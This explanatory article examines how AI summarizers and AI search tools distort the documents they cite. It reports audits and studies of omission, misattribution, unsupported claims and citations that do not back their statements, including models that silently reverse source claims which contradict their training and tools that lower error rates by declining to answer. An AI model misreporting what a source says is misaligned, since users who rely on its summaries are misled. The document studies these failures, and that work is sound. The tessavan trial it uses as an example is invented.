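# How Source-Grounded AI Summarizers Distort Their Sources, and Why People Trust Them

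## What is a source-grounded summarizer, and what counts as distortion?

A source-grounded summarizer is an AI system that writes a summary or an answer from text that a user supplies or the system retrieves. Google's NotebookLM, for example, answers questions about documents that a user uploads, and AI search engines such as Perplexity look up web pages and write a short answer with links. Deep research systems run many searches, often through several cooperating agents, and write a long cited report. Clinical note-writing tools turn the transcript of a consultation into a note for the patient's record. All of these systems rely on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text.

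An LLM without sources writes from what training stored in its parameters. As a result, according to Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, it has no information about a client's files or yesterday's news, it invents answers, and it cannot point to the passage behind a correct one. Supplying a source helps with all three problems but does not guarantee that the output matches the source, and a mismatch can be much harder to notice than an invented answer. For example, a summary may omit a condition or extend a finding to people who weren't studied. Distortion here means any difference between source and output that would give a reader a mistaken idea of what the source contains.

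### How the text reaches the model

Designers can place whole documents in the model's context window, the text an LLM can take in at once, or use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step selects passages and the model writes from those. Whole documents suit comparisons and questions that depend on the entire text, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Route Before Retrieve*. But they cost more to process, and models tend to make poor use of material in the middle of a long input. RAG is cheaper and better at finding single facts, but it depends on the search finding the right passages. Nobody has settled which design is better overall. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) describes the recent literature as contradictory.

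Many products mix the two. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT Enterprise places up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly in the context window. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and 128,000 of them come to roughly 200 pages. If a single document exceeds the limit, the remainder goes only to a search index. A list of limitations at the end of a very long report would therefore reach the model only if a search retrieved it, and OpenAI concedes that this arrangement can struggle with summaries of very large documents. Google gave NotebookLM's chat a window of one million tokens in October 2025, eight times the earlier size according to 9to5Google (2025), but a diagram in Google's *Chat in NotebookLM* shows a retrieval and ranking step between the question and the answer.

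To prepare for retrieval, software splits each document into chunks before anyone asks a question. The default in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide is 800 tokens per chunk, with an overlap of 400 between neighbours, so that a sentence cut short in one chunk usually appears whole in the next. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings. Where the software splits a document can affect whether a search finds the answer. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built such a pipeline and asked it why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The search missed the chunk containing the answer, which referred to the Philippines only as "the country".

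The system converts each question in the same way and looks for the chunks whose numbers are closest. OpenAI illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65% on similarity of meaning, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 28%. Keyword matching reverses the order, scoring them 0% and 40%. Keyword search works better for names and code numbers, though, so many systems run both and merge the results. Both methods have little to match when the request is "summarize this report", which resembles no passage in particular. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the documentation for a tool that the company planned to close in August 2026, listed better support for summarization among the features still missing.

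A reranking model then compares each candidate chunk with the question more closely and ranks the chunks. The LLM receives only the top few, along with the question, and writes its answer. It may insert citations as it writes, or a separate step may match each sentence to a passage afterwards. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* and got far worse citations when they matched passages afterwards to answers the model had written from memory. Products display citations differently. In NotebookLM, hovering over a citation shows the quoted text and clicking it opens that place in the document, according to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*.

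In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides the order of these steps in advance. In an agentic system, as Tang and colleagues explain, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Deep research systems are agentic.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Consider an invented news item about an invented drug:

> In a 12-week trial of 84 adults with migraine, those taking tessavan averaged seven attacks a month, compared with eight for those taking a placebo. The trial excluded people over 65. "It is a promising first step, but I would want a larger trial before prescribing it," said Martin Feld, a neurologist who was not involved in the study.

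A summary is faithful if it agrees with this item, and factual if it agrees with the world. Most summaries that are one are also the other, but not always. Suppose the reporter swapped two digits and the trial really enrolled 48 adults. A summary that gives the number as 84 is then faithful but not factual. If a summary adds that migraine is more common in women than in men, that claim is factual but not faithful, because nothing in the item supports it.

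*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article did not mention the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly gave it as 2016, as did the summary written by the BBC's own journalist.

Researchers disagree about whether adding true information that isn't in the source is an error. Maynez and colleagues considered such additions acceptable if they improved the summary, just as a writer's knowledge of the game improves a sports report. But they found that over 90% of the additions their test systems made from outside the article were wrong, though those systems dated from 2020 and were far weaker than today's. The case for treating every addition as an error is stronger when a tool attaches citations, because a reader who follows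 the link to check a true addition won't find it in the source.

### Five distortions of one passage

Each sentence in the table could appear in a summary of the tessavan item, and each goes wrong in a different way.

| Error | Summary sentence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | In a 12-week trial of 84 adults, those taking tessavan averaged seven migraine attacks a month, against eight on a placebo, with no serious side effects. | The item contains nothing about side effects. |
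| Omission | In a 12-week trial of 84 adults, those taking tessavan averaged seven migraine attacks a month, against eight on a placebo. | The exclusion of people over 65 is gone. |
| Overgeneralization | Tessavan reduces migraine attacks. | A result from 84 adults has become a statement about the drug in general. |
| Misattribution | The trial's investigators said they would want a larger trial before prescribing tessavan. | The remark was Feld's, and Feld had no part in the study. |
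| Attribution drift | Tessavan is a promising first step. | One neurologist's opinion now reads as established fact. |

The overgeneralized sentence is a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantifier such as "some" or "most". Generics are hard to prove wrong. If tessavan helps many people and does nothing for others, "tessavan reduces migraine attacks" still sounds about right. Misattribution credits a remark to the wrong speaker, while attribution drift leaves it with no speaker. A sentence can also contain two errors at once. The drift example leaves out Feld's reservation as well as Feld's name, so it is also an omission.

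Researchers have no agreed vocabulary for these distortions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the field for having several overlapping schemes and no unified one. Maynez and colleagues sort errors by where the material came from. An "extrinsic" hallucination brings in something from outside the source, as the side-effects sentence does, and an "intrinsic" one misuses what the source contains, as when a summary attributes Feld's words to the investigators. Leung and colleagues count sixteen types and group them by the stage of the pipeline that caused them. The word "hallucination" can refer to unsupported additions alone or to nearly everything in the table.

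Omission needs separate treatment because every summary leaves something out. The omission example in the table is accurate word for word, and a 40-year-old with migraine loses little by reading it. But a 70-year-old, or a doctor treating one, would take it as evidence about a case the trial never examined. Whether an omission is an error therefore depends on what the reader needs. One workable test is whether restoring the missing fact would change what the reader concludes or does. By that test, most readers don't need to know how long the trial lasted, but someone who expects to take tessavan for ten years does.

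Whether an answer is complete also depends on the question. If a user asks how many people took part, "84" is a complete answer. Leung and colleagues define incomplete answers as correct answers that miss critical details, but whoever applies the label must decide which details are critical. Maynez and colleagues similarly observe that a good summary reflects an understanding of its intended audience. A tool with no information about the user can't reliably select the details that user needs.

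### Measuring support

Most attempts to measure faithfulness use entailment. A source entails a claim when the claim must be true if the source is true. The tessavan item entails that the drug group averaged one fewer attack a month than the placebo group. It does not entail that the drug works in people over 65, or that it fails in them. A grading prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) counts a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it.

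That rule is harsh on long sentences, so many evaluators first break the text into atomic claims, the smallest statements they can check separately. The side-effects sentence in the table contains five: the trial lasted 12 weeks, it enrolled 84 adults, the tessavan group averaged seven attacks a month, the placebo group averaged eight, and there were no serious side effects. The source supports four of the five, so the sentence scores 80% instead of the zero it would get if graded as a whole.

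Splitting also requires someone to decide how finely to cut and how much context each piece keeps, a problem that Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) discuss in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*. Without mention of the trial, for example, "People taking tessavan average seven attacks a month" is a broader claim than the one in the source.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two further measures for citations. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that are fully supported by the sources they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. For example, a four-sentence answer might draw on the news item and on a pharmacy's price list, where the drug costs $40 a month.

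| Sentence in the answer | Sources cited | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 84 adults. | News item | Fully |
| The trial excluded people over 65, and the drug costs $40 a month. | News item, price list | Each in part, together fully |
| The drug caused no serious side effects. | News item | No |
| Martin Feld wants a larger trial. | None | No citation to check |

Citations fully support two of the four sentences, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. The last sentence doesn't count because it has no citation, even though the news item would have supported it. Three of the four citations count as support, so citation precision is 3/4, or 75%. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation when a statement's citations fully support it together but none does so alone, which is why both citations in the second sentence count.

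The failed citation in the third sentence is a common kind. The news item is about the right drug and trial but doesn't cover the claim it is cited for. *CAGE* (2026) describes the general problem as treating topical relevance as evidence.

Gao and colleagues automated both measures with a model trained to judge entailment. For recall, their program joins the passages cited for a sentence and scores the sentence 1 if the combined text entails it and 0 if not. For precision, a citation gets no credit if the sentence as a whole lacks support or if the citation is irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the remaining citations still support the sentence without it. Applied correctly to the four sentences above, these rules also give 50% and 75%.

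Studies define even "full support" differently. Liu and colleagues require the citation to support all the information in the statement. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) requires it to support most of the information, in wording almost identical to the source's. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

Both measures also assess only what the answer contains. The omission example in the table, with one citation to the news item, would score 100% on each. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it. Neither measure establishes citation faithfulness, which is whether the cited passage influenced the statement or merely happens to agree with it.

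### Kinds of support

Knowing that a sentence passes the entailment test doesn't tell a reader how it relates to the source. Sarkar and colleagues gave four commercial systems a paragraph from an imaginary company's quarterly report, which put total revenue at $847.2 million, and asked for the company's revenue that quarter. One answer repeated the figure, another quoted it with the words around it, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth rephrased the sentence to fit the question, treating "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same thing, which may not be what the user meant. A checker would mark all four as supported. That label is harder to apply when the question is whether the company is doing well, because any answer has to add its own standard for doing well.

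Their remedy is a taxonomy of support relations, organized around what a reader would want to know about the path from source to statement. It is a proposal, and they have not settled the final list, but they name some likely members, and the tessavan item can supply an example of each:

- Quotation: Feld "would want a larger trial before prescribing it".
- Paraphrase: the study did not admit anyone older than 65.
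- Deduction: the tessavan group averaged one fewer attack a month than the placebo group.
- Induction: tessavan would probably lower the number of attacks slightly in other adults under 65 with migraine.
- Support that depends on an assumption: the benefit is small. (This needs a view of what counts as small.)

The quotation takes seconds to check. Checking the induction requires judging whether 84 people are enough, and the source does not strictly entail it, though many readers would find it reasonable. Without "probably", "slightly" and "under 65", the induction is close to "tessavan reduces migraine attacks". Overgeneralization is often an induction written as if it were a paraphrase, and readers cannot tell the difference from a label that is only "supported". Paraphrases can also distort. "Tessavan cut attacks from eight a month to seven" describes a change over time in one group, while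 the source compares two groups, yet the rewording looks harmless.

A single failing mark is just as uninformative. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) objects that FactCC, an early automatic checker, cannot distinguish a mildly paraphrased sentence from a complete fabrication.

Simpler schemes are already in use. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classifies the link between a sentence and its source as quotation, compression, inference or other, a category that includes contradiction. Summarizers mostly compress, which *VisProve* (2026) defines as condensing or reorganizing what the evidence explicitly contains without introducing a new conclusion. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to answer questions and label each sentence of their answers in this way. The models did best on quotation and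 much worse on compression and inference.

Some of that gap may come from the labels. Zhu and colleagues had different people annotate the same English examples and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on which source sentences a statement was based on was 0.64 for single documents and 0.60 for sets of documents, and agreement on the type of relation was only 0.53 and 0.49. Sarkar and colleagues expect annotators to disagree, particularly about support that depends on an assumption, because almost any inference can be described as having an unstated premise. They want the smallest set of relations that annotators can tell apart and readers can use, but they don't specify how small that is.

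## How often do deployed tools distort their sources?

Audits of products in everyday use have found errors in 13% to 76% of answers, depending on the product. The products differ in quality, but much of the spread arises because auditors set different tasks and counted different things as errors.

### Uploaded documents

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on the kind of collection a journalist might assemble for an investigation: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. The researchers wrote five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony with page numbers. They asked each question with 10, 100 and all 300 documents loaded, though ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. One researcher checked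 all 40 responses sentence by sentence.

Twelve of the 40 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15) and 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini.

Invented names and numbers were rare, although several responses included made-up quotations. Most of the errors were interpretations with no basis in the documents, such as describing an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated who it was for. The other common error was attribution drift, as when a senator's opinion at a hearing became a statement of fact about the dangers of TikTok. Hedges such as "is seen as" didn't solve the problem, because they leave out who holds the view. All three tools made both kinds of error, and someone who checked only names, dates and figures would have missed most of them.

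Hagar and colleagues rated 14% of the errors "alarming". In one, ChatGPT presented the ban as a response to Chinese policy, an idea that appears nowhere in the document it cited.

The test was too small to give precise error rates. NotebookLM gave 2 faulty responses out of 15, for a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates compatible with the result) of about 4% to 38%. ChatGPT and Gemini together gave 10 out of 25, for an interval of 23% to 59%, which overlaps with NotebookLM's. If all three tools were equally prone to error, a gap this large between NotebookLM and the others would still occur about 15% of the time. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats the responses as independent, although each tool answered the same five questions two or three times.

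The paper's response counts are also inconsistent. Its methods section lists 10 responses for ChatGPT and 15 for Gemini, but its results section reports 4 faulty responses out of 10 for Gemini and 6 out of 15 for ChatGPT. The results section probably swaps the names, because the error totals fit only if Gemini had six faulty responses and ChatGPT had four. The five alarming errors made up 14% of the total, which implies about 36 errors, and faulty responses averaged 4 errors for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. On that reading, 40% of responses were faulty for both Gemini and ChatGPT.

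The kinds of error Hagar and colleagues found are better evidence than their percentages. They used only one annotator, so the study can't show how often a second reader would have agreed, and people could easily disagree about whether an article's intended audience is evident from its text. The collection also covered only one topic. Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's lower rate to its retrieval and citations, but they acknowledge that the products also differ in their underlying models, so the test can't isolate the cause.

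### News assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC, reports a much larger audit. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

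The journalists rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing (adding a judgement the source doesn't contain). They found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant issue (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
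|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini did much worse than the others because of its sourcing. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of responses. But 42% of Gemini's responses contained no link to a specific page, and 54% made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links with none to CBC. The EBU and BBC suggest this may have happened because the prompts requested a particular broadcaster's material, and Gemini named the broadcaster without linking to it. If so, Gemini's sourcing may be better when users don't request a particular source.

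EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) gives the rate of misrepresentation as 45%. This figure overstates the rate because it includes answers whose only fault was a missing link or too little context. Of the responses that cited a participating broadcaster, 15% misrepresented its content through significant inaccuracies, which is a closer measure. Among the 1,053 responses with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

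The raters also had a stake in the results. They were judging how the tools treated their own organizations' work, and the EBU and BBC want publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. The share of responses with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and some of that variation may reflect differences in how strict the raters were.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. In the BBC's ratings, the share of responses with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in that round to 37% of 237 in the second. That drop is too large to be chance, but the two rounds weren't identical. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made the second round harder. But the organizers chose the later questions further in advance, so fewer of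 them concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. Significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a change small enough to be chance, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

### Distorted or merely out of date?

The 20% figure for accuracy includes answers that were faithful to an old source, so it does not measure source distortion alone. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, lists "lack of fidelity to sources" and "out-of-date information" as separate failures, but the published percentages combine them.

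In one of the guide's examples, Copilot's answer put NATO's membership at 30 and left out Sweden, which had joined in 2024. The answer was faithful to the 2023 CBC article it cited but no longer factual. Another Copilot answer mentioned a bird flu vaccine trial "underway in Oxford" based on a 2006 BBC article.

VRT, the Flemish broadcaster, got an answer from ChatGPT saying that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. The source recorded 219 events, but there was enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%, rather than the 11% the answer implied. A Gemini answer described American tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presented the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

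Following the link helps with only one of these problems. A reader who opened the White House page would have discovered Gemini's mistake, but one who opened the CBC article would have seen the same outdated NATO membership. To catch an outdated answer, the reader has to notice the source's date or consult a newer source.

Some answers had both faults. In May 2025, one Gemini response to Radio France treated Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility, although the White House source it cited had the correct information.

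### Legal research tools

The best-known audit of grounded tools for professionals is now mainly of historical interest. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, on 202 legal questions in spring 2024 for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They registered the questions in advance so they couldn't pick ones the tools got wrong. LexisNexis was advertising "hallucination-free" citations at the time, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations to nearly zero.

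Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about one question in six, and Westlaw on one in three. GPT-4 without any sources hallucinated more often than all three. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. By that standard, the LexisNexis advertising was accurate only in that the links led to real documents.

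In many of the errors, the tool cited a real case but described it wrongly. One Westlaw answer credited the US Supreme Court with a rule that was the opposite of what the court had decided. Another presented an announcement by the company behind the online game *Second Life* as the position of the court hearing a case against that company. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. Lawyers could discover these errors only by reading the cases, which is why Magesh and colleagues consider them potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

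Their hallucination rate doesn't measure source distortion alone either. An answer that correctly reported an old decision would count as hallucinated if a later court had overruled that decision, for the same reason that Copilot's answer about NATO counted as inaccurate.

These products have changed since 2024. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the study good but outdated and mocks people who still cite it against vendors in 2026. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* also advises caution, but reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. A single brief doesn't show how often the tool makes errors.

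A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* from October 2025, produced better results for different products. It covered three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 questions without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and all four did better than a group of lawyers working without generative AI. On average, the specialist tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources.

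Those results don't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were absent, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the published scores cover only companies that were willing to release them. The scores may be a poor guide to the products most American lawyers use.

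### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries Google places above many of its search results. The AI startup Oumi audited them at the request of the *New York Times* in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the *Times* article.

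Unsupported claims were more common than wrong answers. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, covers 1,609 overviews from the later round. About 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited. Another 52% answered correctly but included at least one unsupported claim. Oumi had correct answers only to the questions themselves, so it couldn't tell how many of the unsupported claims were true.

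The overviews also seem to have become less well supported as they became more accurate. Among the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews from both rounds, the share with a correct answer rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The share with a correct answer and an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The *Times* article describes the 37% and 56% as percentages of the correct answers, but Webb's breakdown shows that they are percentages of all overviews. As percentages of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%.

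Two wrong answers from the audit show different ways the links can fail. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. Its linked sources couldn't settle the question, since a Facebook page had no opening date, a travel blog had an inexact one, and a Wikipedia page contained both years. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview reported no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organization's website, which lists him as a member.

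Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version differ by about three points. That answers the complaint about mistakes but not the one about ordinary searches. The *Times* article estimates tens of millions of wrong answers an hour by multiplying the error rate by Google's total number of searches. This estimate would be right only if every search produced an overview and was as difficult as a SimpleQA question.

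The figures for support also have weaknesses. Oumi compared each claim with the passage that Google's link pointed to, along with the page's title and address, so a claim supported elsewhere on the same page could count as unsupported. Oumi graded the claims with an LLM judge it built itself, and it sells tools for building such models. Its staff checked the judge by hand and found few errors, but the sample Webb describes contained only 25 overviews. The audit also didn't compare overviews with ordinary search results, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out, so it can't show whether overviews leave users better or worse informed.

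A summary can match its source and still be wrong if the source is unreliable. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in Oumi's audit. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports on tests of Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode by Common Sense, a group that reviews technology for families. Common Sense found that both tools treated forum and social media posts as comparable to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research, and gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence.

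### Why the rates are hard to compare

Even the two figures from Oumi in this table, which describe the same overviews, differ by a factor of almost two.

| Audit | What the auditors counted | What made it a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagar and colleagues | Responses | Any hallucination | 13% to 40% |
| EBU and BBC | Responses | Any significant issue, including missing links or context | 30% to 76% |
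| Magesh and colleagues | Responses | A false statement or a citation that doesn't support it | 17% to 33% |
| Webb | Overviews | A wrong answer or any unsupported claim | 61% |
| Webb | Claims | No support in the cited passages | 33% |

Citation scores for deep research systems, audits of clinical notes and model leaderboards add further units of their own.

An answer with more claims has more chances to contain an error. If each claim has probability *p* of being wrong and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of containing at least one error. With a 2% chance of error per claim and 20 claims, that is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A vendor could truthfully advertise this tool as 98% accurate even though a third of its answers contain an error. At the same error rate, the chance would be about 10% for an answer with 5 claims and 87% for a report with 100.

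Longer answers probably explain part of Westlaw's poor result in 2024. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at its usual rate per word, its share of hallucinated answers would have risen from 17% to about 26%, roughly half the way to Westlaw's 33%.

In practice, errors are not independent. In the TikTok test, NotebookLM made six errors, all in two of its 15 responses. If the errors had been scattered at random, they would have affected about five responses. When errors cluster like this, fewer responses are faulty than the formula predicts, but each faulty one contains more errors on average.

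Longer answers can also have an advantage when a test rewards completeness. The lawyers in the Vals AI test tended to write brief replies, and Vals AI thinks they lost points because their replies left out elements of the reference answers. Failing an answer for a single error favours short answers instead.

Declining to answer also lowers a tool's error rate. Across all 202 questions that Magesh and colleagues asked, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI. But 62% of its answers were incomplete, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI, meaning that the tool declined to answer, missed the point or cited nothing. Of the remaining answers, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's contained hallucinations, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

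## Why do systems get a source wrong when it is in front of them?

Some errors occur because the relevant passage never reaches the model, and others occur when the model receives the passage but misreports it. Researchers have suggested many causes for the second kind, but they have tested only some of them by changing the suspected cause and checking whether the errors change.

### Errors before the model writes

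Leung and colleagues put 3,108 English questions about documents in finance, law and medicine to the kind of RAG pipeline that companies use, and 27% of the answers were wrong. Their taxonomy includes errors from every stage:

- Chunking: asked what platform Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019, the system replied that the documents didn't specify one. The sentence naming an online booking platform fell just outside the chunk that the search retrieved.
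- Retrieval: a question covered the financing of two companies, Vanguard Media Group and Energex, but all the top chunks concerned only one of them. The answer presented Vanguard's purchase of a studio for $200 million as financing, when the company had actually raised $100 million.
- Reranking: asked which of two defendants received the longer sentence, the system named G. Torres, who got four years, and added that the text didn't mention H. Price's sentence. The search had found the chunk with Price's eight years, but the reranker placed it too low to pass on.
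- Generation: asked how much Green Fields raised in December 2018, the system replied that the company raised nothing. The retrieved text covered 2018 but contained nothing about fundraising, so the system should have declined to answer.

The Sunrise Holidays answer agreed with the chunks the model received, even though the full document contained the platform's name. A checker that compared the answer only with those chunks would have passed it.

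Leung and colleagues used an LLM-based classifier to assign each wrong answer to a stage of the pipeline. They then changed the pipeline to split documents at sentence boundaries and pass more chunks to the model, and reran the questions.

| Stage | Wrong answers before the changes | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |
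| Total | 832 | 534 |

This is good evidence that chunking and search caused many of the errors, though it doesn't show how much each change helped, because the researchers made them together. The counts by stage are rough, since the classifier's labels matched those of human annotators only 58% of the time on 377 of the original wrong answers. By either count, though, most errors began before the model started writing. The annotators traced 43% of those answers to retrieval and 25% to generation, while the classifier's figures were 34% and 32%.

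Of the 832 wrong answers, 178 misinterpreted text that the model had received, and only 34 were outright fabrications. The classifier attributed just four to the model relying on its own knowledge, probably because most of the questions were about companies and court cases that the model had no other way of knowing about.

Putting a whole document in the context window avoids errors from chunking, retrieval and reranking. The model can still misreport the document, particularly when the document contradicts something the model learned in training.

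### When a source contradicts the model's knowledge

Current models usually repeat a simple false statement when it appears in their prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and put one false sentence before each, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeated it 98% of the time.

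The models were less likely to adopt the false sentence if they had already answered the question themselves. When Jeripity Venkata let them answer first and then showed them the false sentence, Claude and GPT-5.5 each switched to the false answer about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time on the best-known facts. In a smaller test with 100 questions, all five models followed the document essentially 100% of the time when instructed to use only the document.

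In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found much more resistance. They established what each of six models believed, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a witch's dance party. The models were told to answer only from the passage, but every model did worse when the passage contradicted its beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on absurd passages than on agreeing ones.

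However, contradiction made little difference when the task was to copy out the sentence containing the answer. The two studies may differ because Jeripity Venkata's questions required only copying a name, while the questions that models struggled with in Sun and colleagues' study usually required rephrasing or inference. Summarizing is closer to rephrasing, so the 98% and 99% figures probably overstate how faithful models would be as summarizers.

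Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested summarization directly in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair had the same structure and style, but one claim agreed with what models treat as true and the other contradicted it. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unaltered, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer.

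All 22 models and training checkpoints tested did worse on the contradicting documents, by 4 to 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with 99% of its summaries faithful when the source matched its beliefs and 67% when it didn't. The gap was close to zero on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, where the models had no confident belief. Since the documents in each pair differed only in the claim, this is strong evidence that the conflict causes the errors.

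Users would notice some of these failures immediately, though, because Zahraei and colleagues count a refusal to summarize as unfaithful. On contradicting documents about safety-related topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude refused 47% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1% of the time. A 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, a family of open models, silently reversed 47% of such claims.

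Whether a model silently reverses a claim may also depend on how official the source sounds. When seven models summarized 328 real posts containing health misinformation, 37% to 46% of each model's summaries were unfaithful, mostly because they hedged the posts' claims. Across two sets of prompts, only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed a claim.

Telling a model to be faithful does not always make it more faithful. Zahraei and colleagues gave 15 models such an instruction, which raised GPT-4o's faithfulness by 17.5 points but lowered that of five other models. One of the five was Google's Gemma 3 12B, which without the instruction had often reported a false claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction prohibited adding knowledge or opinion, which ruled out the disclaimers as well as the distortions.

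### What training contributes

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on example answers and then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap between agreeing and contradicting documents after each stage. For the large Tulu 3 model, the gap was 4 points after training on examples and 31 points after training on preferences.

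That comparison shows when the gap grew but not which part of the training caused it, so the researchers trained small models with and without the safety data, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers. By the end of preference training, the gap on safety-related topics was 7.5 points smaller in the models trained without that data. Their overall gap was only slightly smaller, at 20.2 instead of 21.8, because they were slightly less faithful on other factual topics.

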